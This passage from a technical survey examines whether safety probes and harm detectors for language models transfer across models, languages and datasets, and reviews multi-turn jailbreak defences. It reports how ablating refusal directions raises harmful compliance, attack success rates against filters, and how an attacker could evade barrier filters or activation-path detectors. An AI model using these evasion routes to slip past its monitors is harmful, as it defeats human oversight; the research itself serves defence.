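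On all four distilled models, the frozen probe kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent the angle predicts. On the chat models, it sometimes kept more than predicted and sometimes less. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it is based on four model families.

Unequal noise could produce such differences. Let $\sigma_1$ be the spread along the old direction and $\sigma_2$ the spread along the perpendicular direction towards which the gap has turned. If the two kinds of noise are uncorrelated, the frozen probe keeps this share of the separation that the best flat boundary could reach:

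$$\frac{d_{\text{frozen}}}{d_{\text{refitted}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2\tan^2\theta}}$$

With equal spreads, this share is $\cos\theta$. At 35 degrees, it is 94 percent if the new direction is twice as noisy as the old one, because a refitted probe would gain little from using the new direction. If the new direction is half as noisy, the share is 58 percent.

### The old probe keeps its faults

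The probes were less accurate on harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of 1,319 such prompts from OR-Bench, compared with 0 to 3 percent of ordinary instructions. They flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The ranking had hardly changed, so an offset in the scores is a likely cause, as it was when Shire and Kim updated a model but kept the probe frozen. Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. A threshold that flagged 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

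Tsatsos also trained classifiers that used only the text. The best of them had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below every probe, and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where the probes ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. The Llama probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03 on OR-Bench, so the signal that transferred to the successor may have been mostly how harmful a prompt sounds.

Tsatsos gave the models only single messages, without a chat template, so the experiment did not test whether an old probe would work on a new model in the middle of a conversation.

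### The refusal direction in other languages

Translation changes the wording of a request but should preserve its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They computed refusal directions with the method of Arditi and colleagues, then removed or added a direction while models responded to 572 harmful prompts in each language.

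The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that three of the models complied with before any change.

| Model | English | Other languages except Yoruba | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 2.3 to 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 8.7 to 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.0 to 7.9 | 56.6 |

Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction also raised compliance, to around 90 percent or more in every language except Yoruba, where it still rose substantially. Adding the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, where adding the English direction on Gemma lowered compliance only from 58 to 28 percent.

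The refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why one could replace another. But harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. If $p$ is a prompt's average distance to others of its own class and $q$ its average distance to the other class, the score is

$$\frac{q-p}{\max(p,q)}$$

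averaged over all prompts. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that run into each other. In English it was 0.50 on Llama, 0.39 on Qwen and 0.31 on Gemma. In German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese it was between 0.20 and 0.32 on all three models.

Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. This suggests that the direction stays the same across languages while some harmful prompts move less far along it. A detector with a frozen threshold would then miss more of these prompts, and refitting could not recover all of them if the classes had partly merged. But the researchers did not test a detector, and the silhouette score is a poor substitute for AUROC because it includes distances in directions unrelated to harm. On Llama and Qwen, Yoruba had a higher silhouette score than German, although both models complied with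 most harmful requests in Yoruba.

Yoruba was also the only one of the 14 languages with very little training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

| Language | Compliance before | After adding the English direction | English compliance after removing this language's direction | Silhouette score |
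|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 93.2% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 5.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 33.2% | 0.065 |

Without any change, the model complied with 4.9 percent of the English prompts, and removing the Bashkir direction barely changed that rate. The English direction, however, halved compliance in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, but resembled it more at later layers.

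Developers will usually fit a direction in English and use it in other languages, which worked better than the reverse. Poor translations may explain some of the weaker results in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova used machine translation and checked it through related languages, without native knowledge of any of the three languages.

### From synthetic text to other data

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen detectors instead of steering models, and changed the texts as well as the wording. Its probes are designed to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, for example because it concerns medicine or investments. These conversations may be entirely legitimate, so the result applies to harm detection only by analogy.

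GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short training texts in English, French, German and Hindi, in several tones and styles. The researchers removed texts whose label could be predicted from a single word, such as "trivial". They then trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B, including attention probes. The average AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and 0.916 on six other datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Average tokens | Result |
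|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 276 | AUROC 0.95 |
| Aya Redteaming | Harmful prompts in several languages | 23 | AUROC 0.90 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 | Similar to language-model classifiers |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 328 | Similar to language-model classifiers |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses tools | 804 | Many high-stakes cases missed |
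| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | Worse than nearly every language-model classifier |

The overall average implies an AUROC of about 0.91 for the last four datasets together.

On Mental Health, the probes raised false alarms on very short messages with no context and on long posts about depression that also discussed ways of coping. Wrong labels probably do not explain the weak result, since human reviewers agreed with 92 percent of the Mental Health labels they checked, compared with 75 percent on Aya Redteaming. On ToolACE, the stakes sometimes depended on how a company used the model. Giving a stock price, for example, is routine in most settings but high-stakes at a trading firm.

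*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested other probes on the same six datasets but scored them with a log-space version of AUROC, which is not comparable with ordinary AUROC. On Llama 3.1, the best scores were 28.5 percent on Aya Redteaming, 55.6 percent on ToolACE and at least 77 percent on the other four. ToolACE was difficult in both studies, and the ordinary AUROC of 0.90 on Aya Redteaming may make that dataset look easier than it is.

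Despite a good average, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases when false positives were limited to 1 percent, and the best language-model classifier caught 55 percent. Much of the loss could be recovered with more training data. On the four datasets with spare labelled examples, adding 32 of them to the training data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it to over 0.97.

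The training texts were all single messages, while three of the test datasets consist of conversations. A probe that reads every token can evidently still work on ordinary conversations after training only on single messages. These conversations were short, though, and attention probes failed on Gemini when the inputs were more than a thousand times as long as those in ToolACE.

Wiryadi (2026) translated the test datasets into Indonesian and applied probes of this kind without retraining them. The average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. The change of language mattered much less than moving from synthetic to real text, which had lowered performance by 6 to 13 percent. If the probes were trained on the original texts in four languages, that variety may have helped.

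### What the successful transfers share

These experiments changed the weights, the language or the wording, but kept the relation between content and label the same. Tsatsos gave every model identical prompts. The translations were meant to preserve the meaning of each request. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their training and test texts by the same definition, and discarded ambiguous cases. The same explanation fits the conversations of Lampinen and colleagues, in which general facts kept their order while answers on the topic under discussion reversed.

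This explanation is an inference, since none of the transfer studies changed the relation between content and label while holding everything else fixed. A constant relation is also not enough. Probes missed many of Doda's harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and many of the plain requests from new datasets in *False Sense of Security*, even though all of these requests kept their labels.

Some of the successes may come from shortcuts that still worked after the change. A probe that had only learned to tell questions from instructions would probably still do so in a successor model or in Indonesian, because neither change turns a question into an instruction. New texts are a harder test. When Tsatsos moved the base models' probes from XSTest to OR-Bench, AUROC fell by 0.09 to 0.24, far more than when the model changed.

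The high-stakes probes are better evidence that a direction can follow content, because they did much better on the new datasets than a classifier based on word statistics. They still reacted to surface cues in some of the roughly 100 difficult prompts McKenzie and colleagues wrote by hand. A harmless question about collecting a food delivery counted as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A request for help harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a travel itinerary.

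## Boundaries drawn over the whole conversation

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that even the final answer in a Crescendo attack can resemble a harmless one internally. Some researchers therefore classify the sequence of states a conversation passes through instead of a single state. They hope that leading a model from an innocent topic to a forbidden one produces a recognisable pattern, whatever the topic or wording. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) lists several ways to use the history, such as reasoning over the dialogue so far, carrying a memory from turn to turn, or adding up evidence of risk.

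### What a path keeps when the states move

Let $v_t$ be the activation after the user's message number $t$. Suppose that a new context rotates every activation by $R$ and then adds the same offset $c$. Either change can defeat a frozen boundary, but the distance between successive states stays the same:

$$\|(Rv_t+c)-(Rv_{t-1}+c)\|=\|R(v_t-v_{t-1})\|=\|v_t-v_{t-1}\|$$

The offset cancels, and a rotation preserves lengths. A detector that used only these distances would work as well as before.

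This argument requires the shift to be the same at every turn. If a role play begins at turn five, the jump into it lengthens the path, even when the story is harmless. A change of scale also alters every distance. Distances also don't show direction, so a user who moves from tax to gardening to football may travel as far as an attacker. *NeuroFilter* (2026) keeps the direction by using "activation velocity", the whole vector of change from one turn to the next. A constant offset still cancels out, but a rotation would change the vector.

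### A barrier for dialogue

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) apply a method that engineers use to keep robots out of dangerous states. A barrier function assigns each state a number whose sign marks it as safe or unsafe, and the controller rejects actions that would lead to an unsafe state. Hu, Robey and Liu treat the user's messages in a dialogue as the actions.

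The states are not activations of the chat model. A separate, much smaller model turns each user message into a vector $u_k$ and each reply into a vector $z_k$. Two small neural networks, $f$ and $g$, then describe how the dialogue develops:

$$x_k=f(x_{k-1},u_k),\qquad z_k=g(x_k,u_k),\qquad x_0=0$$

The state $x_k$ is a list of 768 numbers that summarises the conversation so far. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ until $g$ predicts the vectors of the real replies as closely as possible.

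A third network predicts how harmful the next reply will be. GPT-4o had scored the training replies from 1 to 5, with only 5 counting as unsafe. The safety score is the predicted probability of a 5 minus that of the likeliest safe score:

$$h(x_{k-1},u_k)=p(5)-\max_{y\le4}p(y)$$

A negative value means that the network expects a safe reply. The barrier function takes the worst case over the set $U$ of messages that a user might plausibly send next, and adds a safety margin $\eta$:

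$$\phi_k(x)=\max_{u\in U}h(x,u)+\eta$$

The dialogue is in the safe set when $\phi_k$ is negative. To keep it there, Hu and colleagues require two things at every turn:

$$\phi_k(x_{k-1})<0\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{u\in U}\phi_{k+1}\big(f(x_{k-1},u)\big)<0$$

The first condition means that no plausible next message gets a harmful reply. The second means that no plausible next message leads to a state where the message after it could get one.

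### What the theorem guarantees

If both conditions hold, the theorem implies that no sequence of plausible messages can jailbreak the model. This conclusion depends on three assumptions: the network $f$ accurately describes how the dialogue develops, a negative $h$ means that the reply is actually safe, and the maximum covers every message a user could send.

None of these is guaranteed. The researchers fitted $f$ and $h$ to examples, and the proof goes from the predicted label to the real one in a single step. Engineers can verify a learned barrier for some robots because the equations of motion are known, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still difficult when the dynamics are also learned.

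No one can calculate the maximum over all plausible messages, either. A corollary avoids the need to do so by assuming that the attack messages in the data are the worst possible ones. In use, the filter calculates $h$ for the message the user sent and blocks it if $h+\eta\ge0$. The filter is then a classifier with memory, and experiments are needed to determine how reliable it is in a new context.

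### Tests on other attacks and other models

The training conversations were attacks on GPT-3.5 using four methods: ActorAttack, Crescendo, Acronym and Opposite-day (unrelated to the opposite-day test of factuality probes). On GPT-4o, with $\eta$ at 0.001, the filter lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 60 to 3.5 percent and Crescendo's from 56.5 to 26 percent. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lowered ActorAttack's rate from 54 to 11 percent and Crescendo's from 37 to 30 percent.

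Transfer to new models is partly automatic. According to the equations, the state depends only on the user's messages, so the same messages get the same score whichever model answers them. But this also means the filter does not use the model's replies, which in some Crescendo conversations had helped make the final answer look harmless.

Transfer to new attacks is a harder test. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of training, the filter still lowered ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 42.5 to 17.5 percent and Opposite-day's from 40.5 to 15 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reduced data lowered them to 18 and 21 percent, so the filter was clearly better only against Opposite-day. When only ActorAttack was left out, its success rate with the filter was 6.5 percent, which suggests that the variety of attacks in training matters.

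*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the released filter on Llama-3.1-8B with seven attacks, with $\eta$ set to 0. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | In the filter's training data | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | yes | 45.0 | 7.5 |
| Crescendo | yes | 74.2 | 60.0 |
| ICON | no | 86.7 | 7.5 |
| AMA | no | 48.3 | 31.7 |
| Chain of Attacks | no | 98.3 | 87.4 |
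| Foot-in-the-Door | no | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| X-Teaming | no | 90.8 | 85.8 |

The filter nearly stopped ICON, which was not in its training data, but hardly affected three other attacks it wasn't trained on. It also did poorly against Crescendo, which was in its training data. A larger margin would block more attacks, and Hu and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.0005.

However, a small change in the margin $\eta$ can greatly change how much the filter blocks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the researchers counted every blocked question as a wrong answer. GPT-4o scored 87.0 percent without the filter, 85.1 with $\eta$ at 0 and 62.7 with $\eta$ at 0.001. If the filter blocked questions regardless of whether GPT-4o would have answered them correctly, it blocked about 2 percent of them with $\eta$ at 0 and 28 percent with $\eta$ at 0.001. The shares were nearly the same for four other models.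 The filter was trained only on attack conversations, with their milder turns as the safe examples, so exam questions were a new kind of input.

Hu and colleagues also tested the filter against an attacker who knows how it works. For each message, the attacker generated three versions and sent the one with the highest barrier score. Crescendo's success rate against the filtered GPT-3.5 rose only from 43.0 to 43.5 percent. But the filter is most likely to block the highest-scoring version, so an attacker trying to evade it would send the lowest-scoring one.

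*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies learned barriers to a language model's own internal states. Shifts in the model's activations would therefore affect these barriers, a problem that using a separate embedding model avoids.

### Five features of a path through activation space

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, measures the path in the chat model's own activations. At each user message, the method takes the activation $v_t$ of the last token, with the whole conversation so far as input. From the change $\Delta_t=v_t-v_{t-1}$ it computes five numbers:

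| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Size of the latest step | $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$ |
| Similarity to the previous state | $\cos(v_t,v_{t-1})$ |
| Length of the path so far | $C_t=\sum_{i=2}^{t}\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$ |
| Change in step size | $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert-\lVert\Delta_{t-1}\rVert$ |
| Average step | $\bar d_t=C_t/(t-1)$ |

A classifier made of 300 small decision trees takes these numbers and $v_t$ as input, and flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5. Kulkarni tested it on 797 conversations written by a language model, 597 of them attacks. On Gemma 3 27B, adding the five features raised detection from 76.2 to 93.8 percent, with a false positive rate of 3.5 percent. Kulkarni's explanation, "adversarial restlessness," is that an attack has to move through several phases, each of which shifts the activation, so the path becomes unusually long.

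Using only the path features, without the activation $v_t$, classifiers on four models caught 87 to 93 percent of attacks but also flagged 57 to 74 percent of harmless conversations. The low false positive rate therefore depends on including $v_t$, which lets the classifier draw an ordinary boundary between single states.

The features also reveal how long the conversation has lasted. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the inputs because it was confounded with the label, but the remaining features still determine it:

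$$t=1+\frac{C_t}{\bar d_t}$$

In the synthetic attacks, the first openly harmful turn came on average 81 percent of the way through the conversation. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, it came about 26 percent of the way through, so a rule that had learned to associate harm with late turns would be wrong there.

One result does favour tracking how the conversation develops. The classifier flagged 22 to 26 percent of the synthetic attacks before the first openly harmful turn. When Kulkarni generated attacks with a longer phase of gradual steering, averaging 6.7 turns instead of 1.9, the share rose to between 66 and 83 percent. This required labels that marked the steering turns separately. With one label for the whole conversation, the false positive rate was 50 to 59 percent, probably because the harmless opening turns of attacks were then labelled harmful.

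### Leaving out a source or changing the model

Trained on the synthetic conversations alone, the classifier flagged 99.1 percent of harmless conversations in LMSYS. Kulkarni therefore combined three sources for training: the synthetic data, LMSYS, and SafeDialBench, a benchmark that supplied only attacks. Leaving out one source at a time and testing on it gave these ranges across four models:

| Source left out | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
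|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 0% | none in the test |
| None (tested on all three) | 85–89% | 2–4% |

The classifiers seem to have learned to recognize the SafeDialBench dataset itself. They caught at least 99.5 percent of its attacks when it was in the training data and none when it was not. SafeDialBench contains no harmless conversations, so a classifier can label everything that resembles it an attack, the same shortcut that the single-class datasets in Fomin's collection allow.

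An offset may explain part of the LMSYS result, since every conversation scored above the threshold, but probably not all of it, because adding LMSYS data to the training set also improved the ranking. Refitting worked fairly well, with single-turn AUROC reaching 0.88 to 0.91, but the classifiers still caught only 52 to 58 percent of LMSYS attacks. These "attacks" are conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged a message, so many may be direct requests with no gradual steering.

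The signal appeared in all four models, with detection rates of 89 to 96 percent on synthetic data when each model had its own classifier. Classifiers using only the five path features did not transfer between models. Their F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 50.4 percent on other models and 62.7 to 73.1 percent on their own. If these figures count whole conversations, flagging every conversation would score 69.8 percent, so the classifiers had learned little that could transfer. Differences in activation scale may also contribute, because a step of a given length can be large in one model and small in another. Rescaling each model's distances would test this.

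Kulkarni estimates that an attacker would have to suppress 80 to 90 percent of the movement in the harmful turns to escape detection. However, the test edited stored activations and did not involve writing messages that would produce them.

### Predicting an attack's success from its first turns

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) measures the conversation's path outside the chat model, as Hu and colleagues do. It turns each message and reply into a vector, using either weighted word counts or an embedding model. Its features include the length $L$ of the path, the distance $D$ from its first point to its last, and its directness $D/L$. Other features describe the timing of changes, such as the longest run in which a coordinate never rises.

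All 7,525 conversations were Crescendo attacks on four models, and the classifier had to predict which would succeed, a narrower task than detecting attacks. It reached an AUROC of 0.991, almost entirely because of conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. Removing the number of turns from the inputs did not change the result, because the classifier could use the length of the path instead.

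The researchers then kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut each to six. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between the classes shrank from 3.35 standard deviations to at most 0.74. The table shows how prediction improved as more turns became available, for the word-count version and the text classifier Llama Guard 4.

| Turns available | Path features, AUROC | Llama Guard 4, AUROC |
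|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |

The first two turns give only weak information about the outcome. At the classifier's default threshold, about 31 percent of its alarms at that point were correct, compared with 22 percent for random alarms. The comparison with Llama Guard is also less favourable than it looks. Every conversation was an attack, so even a perfect attack detector would flag them all and score 0.5.

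Equalising conversation length also removed most of the attacks that an early warning should catch. About 640 of some 5,200 successful attacks lasted six turns, so the test covers only the slowest eighth. The target model is another possible shortcut, because success rates ranged from 48 to 81 percent across models and the style of the replies may show which model is answering.

Ozmen and Majumdar report no results on transfer to another attack, which they name as the next step. They found similar accuracy with word counts and with the embedding model, but they trained a new classifier for each, and different features mattered. This is evidence that both representations contain the signal, but it doesn't show that a boundary trained on one would work on the other without retraining.

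### Whether paths remove the need for transfer

A path classifier still assumes that harmful conversations in a new context develop in the same way as before, just as a fixed boundary assumes that harmful states lie on the same side as before. Ben-David and colleagues' bound applies to both, because its inputs can be whole paths as well as single states. The joint error therefore remains unknown without labelled conversations from the new context.

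Reducing a conversation to a few path features may sometimes make a good rule easier to find, but it can do no more than that. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) tests a monitor for AI agents that doesn't read activations. The monitor reached an F1 of 0.81 with all five groups of features, 0.76 with path features alone, and 0.68 with every group except path features.

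The best evidence of transfer to new attacks comes from a method that reads the conversation as text. Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to list signs of manipulation before each reply, weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and decide whether to answer. Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, the two attacks left out of training, succeeded 20.0 and 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 and 31.7 percent against the barrier. The model also answered 93 percent of the harmless prompts in PHTest. However, training had covered five other attack methods, and the list of signs reflects manipulation tactics researchers already knew.

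Two people can still send the same messages for different reasons. *One Turn Too Late* avoids having to guess the reason. Its detector aims to identify the first turn at which delivering the reply would make the conversation so far sufficient for harmful action, so an attacker and a student who had collected the same information would reach the limit at the same turn.
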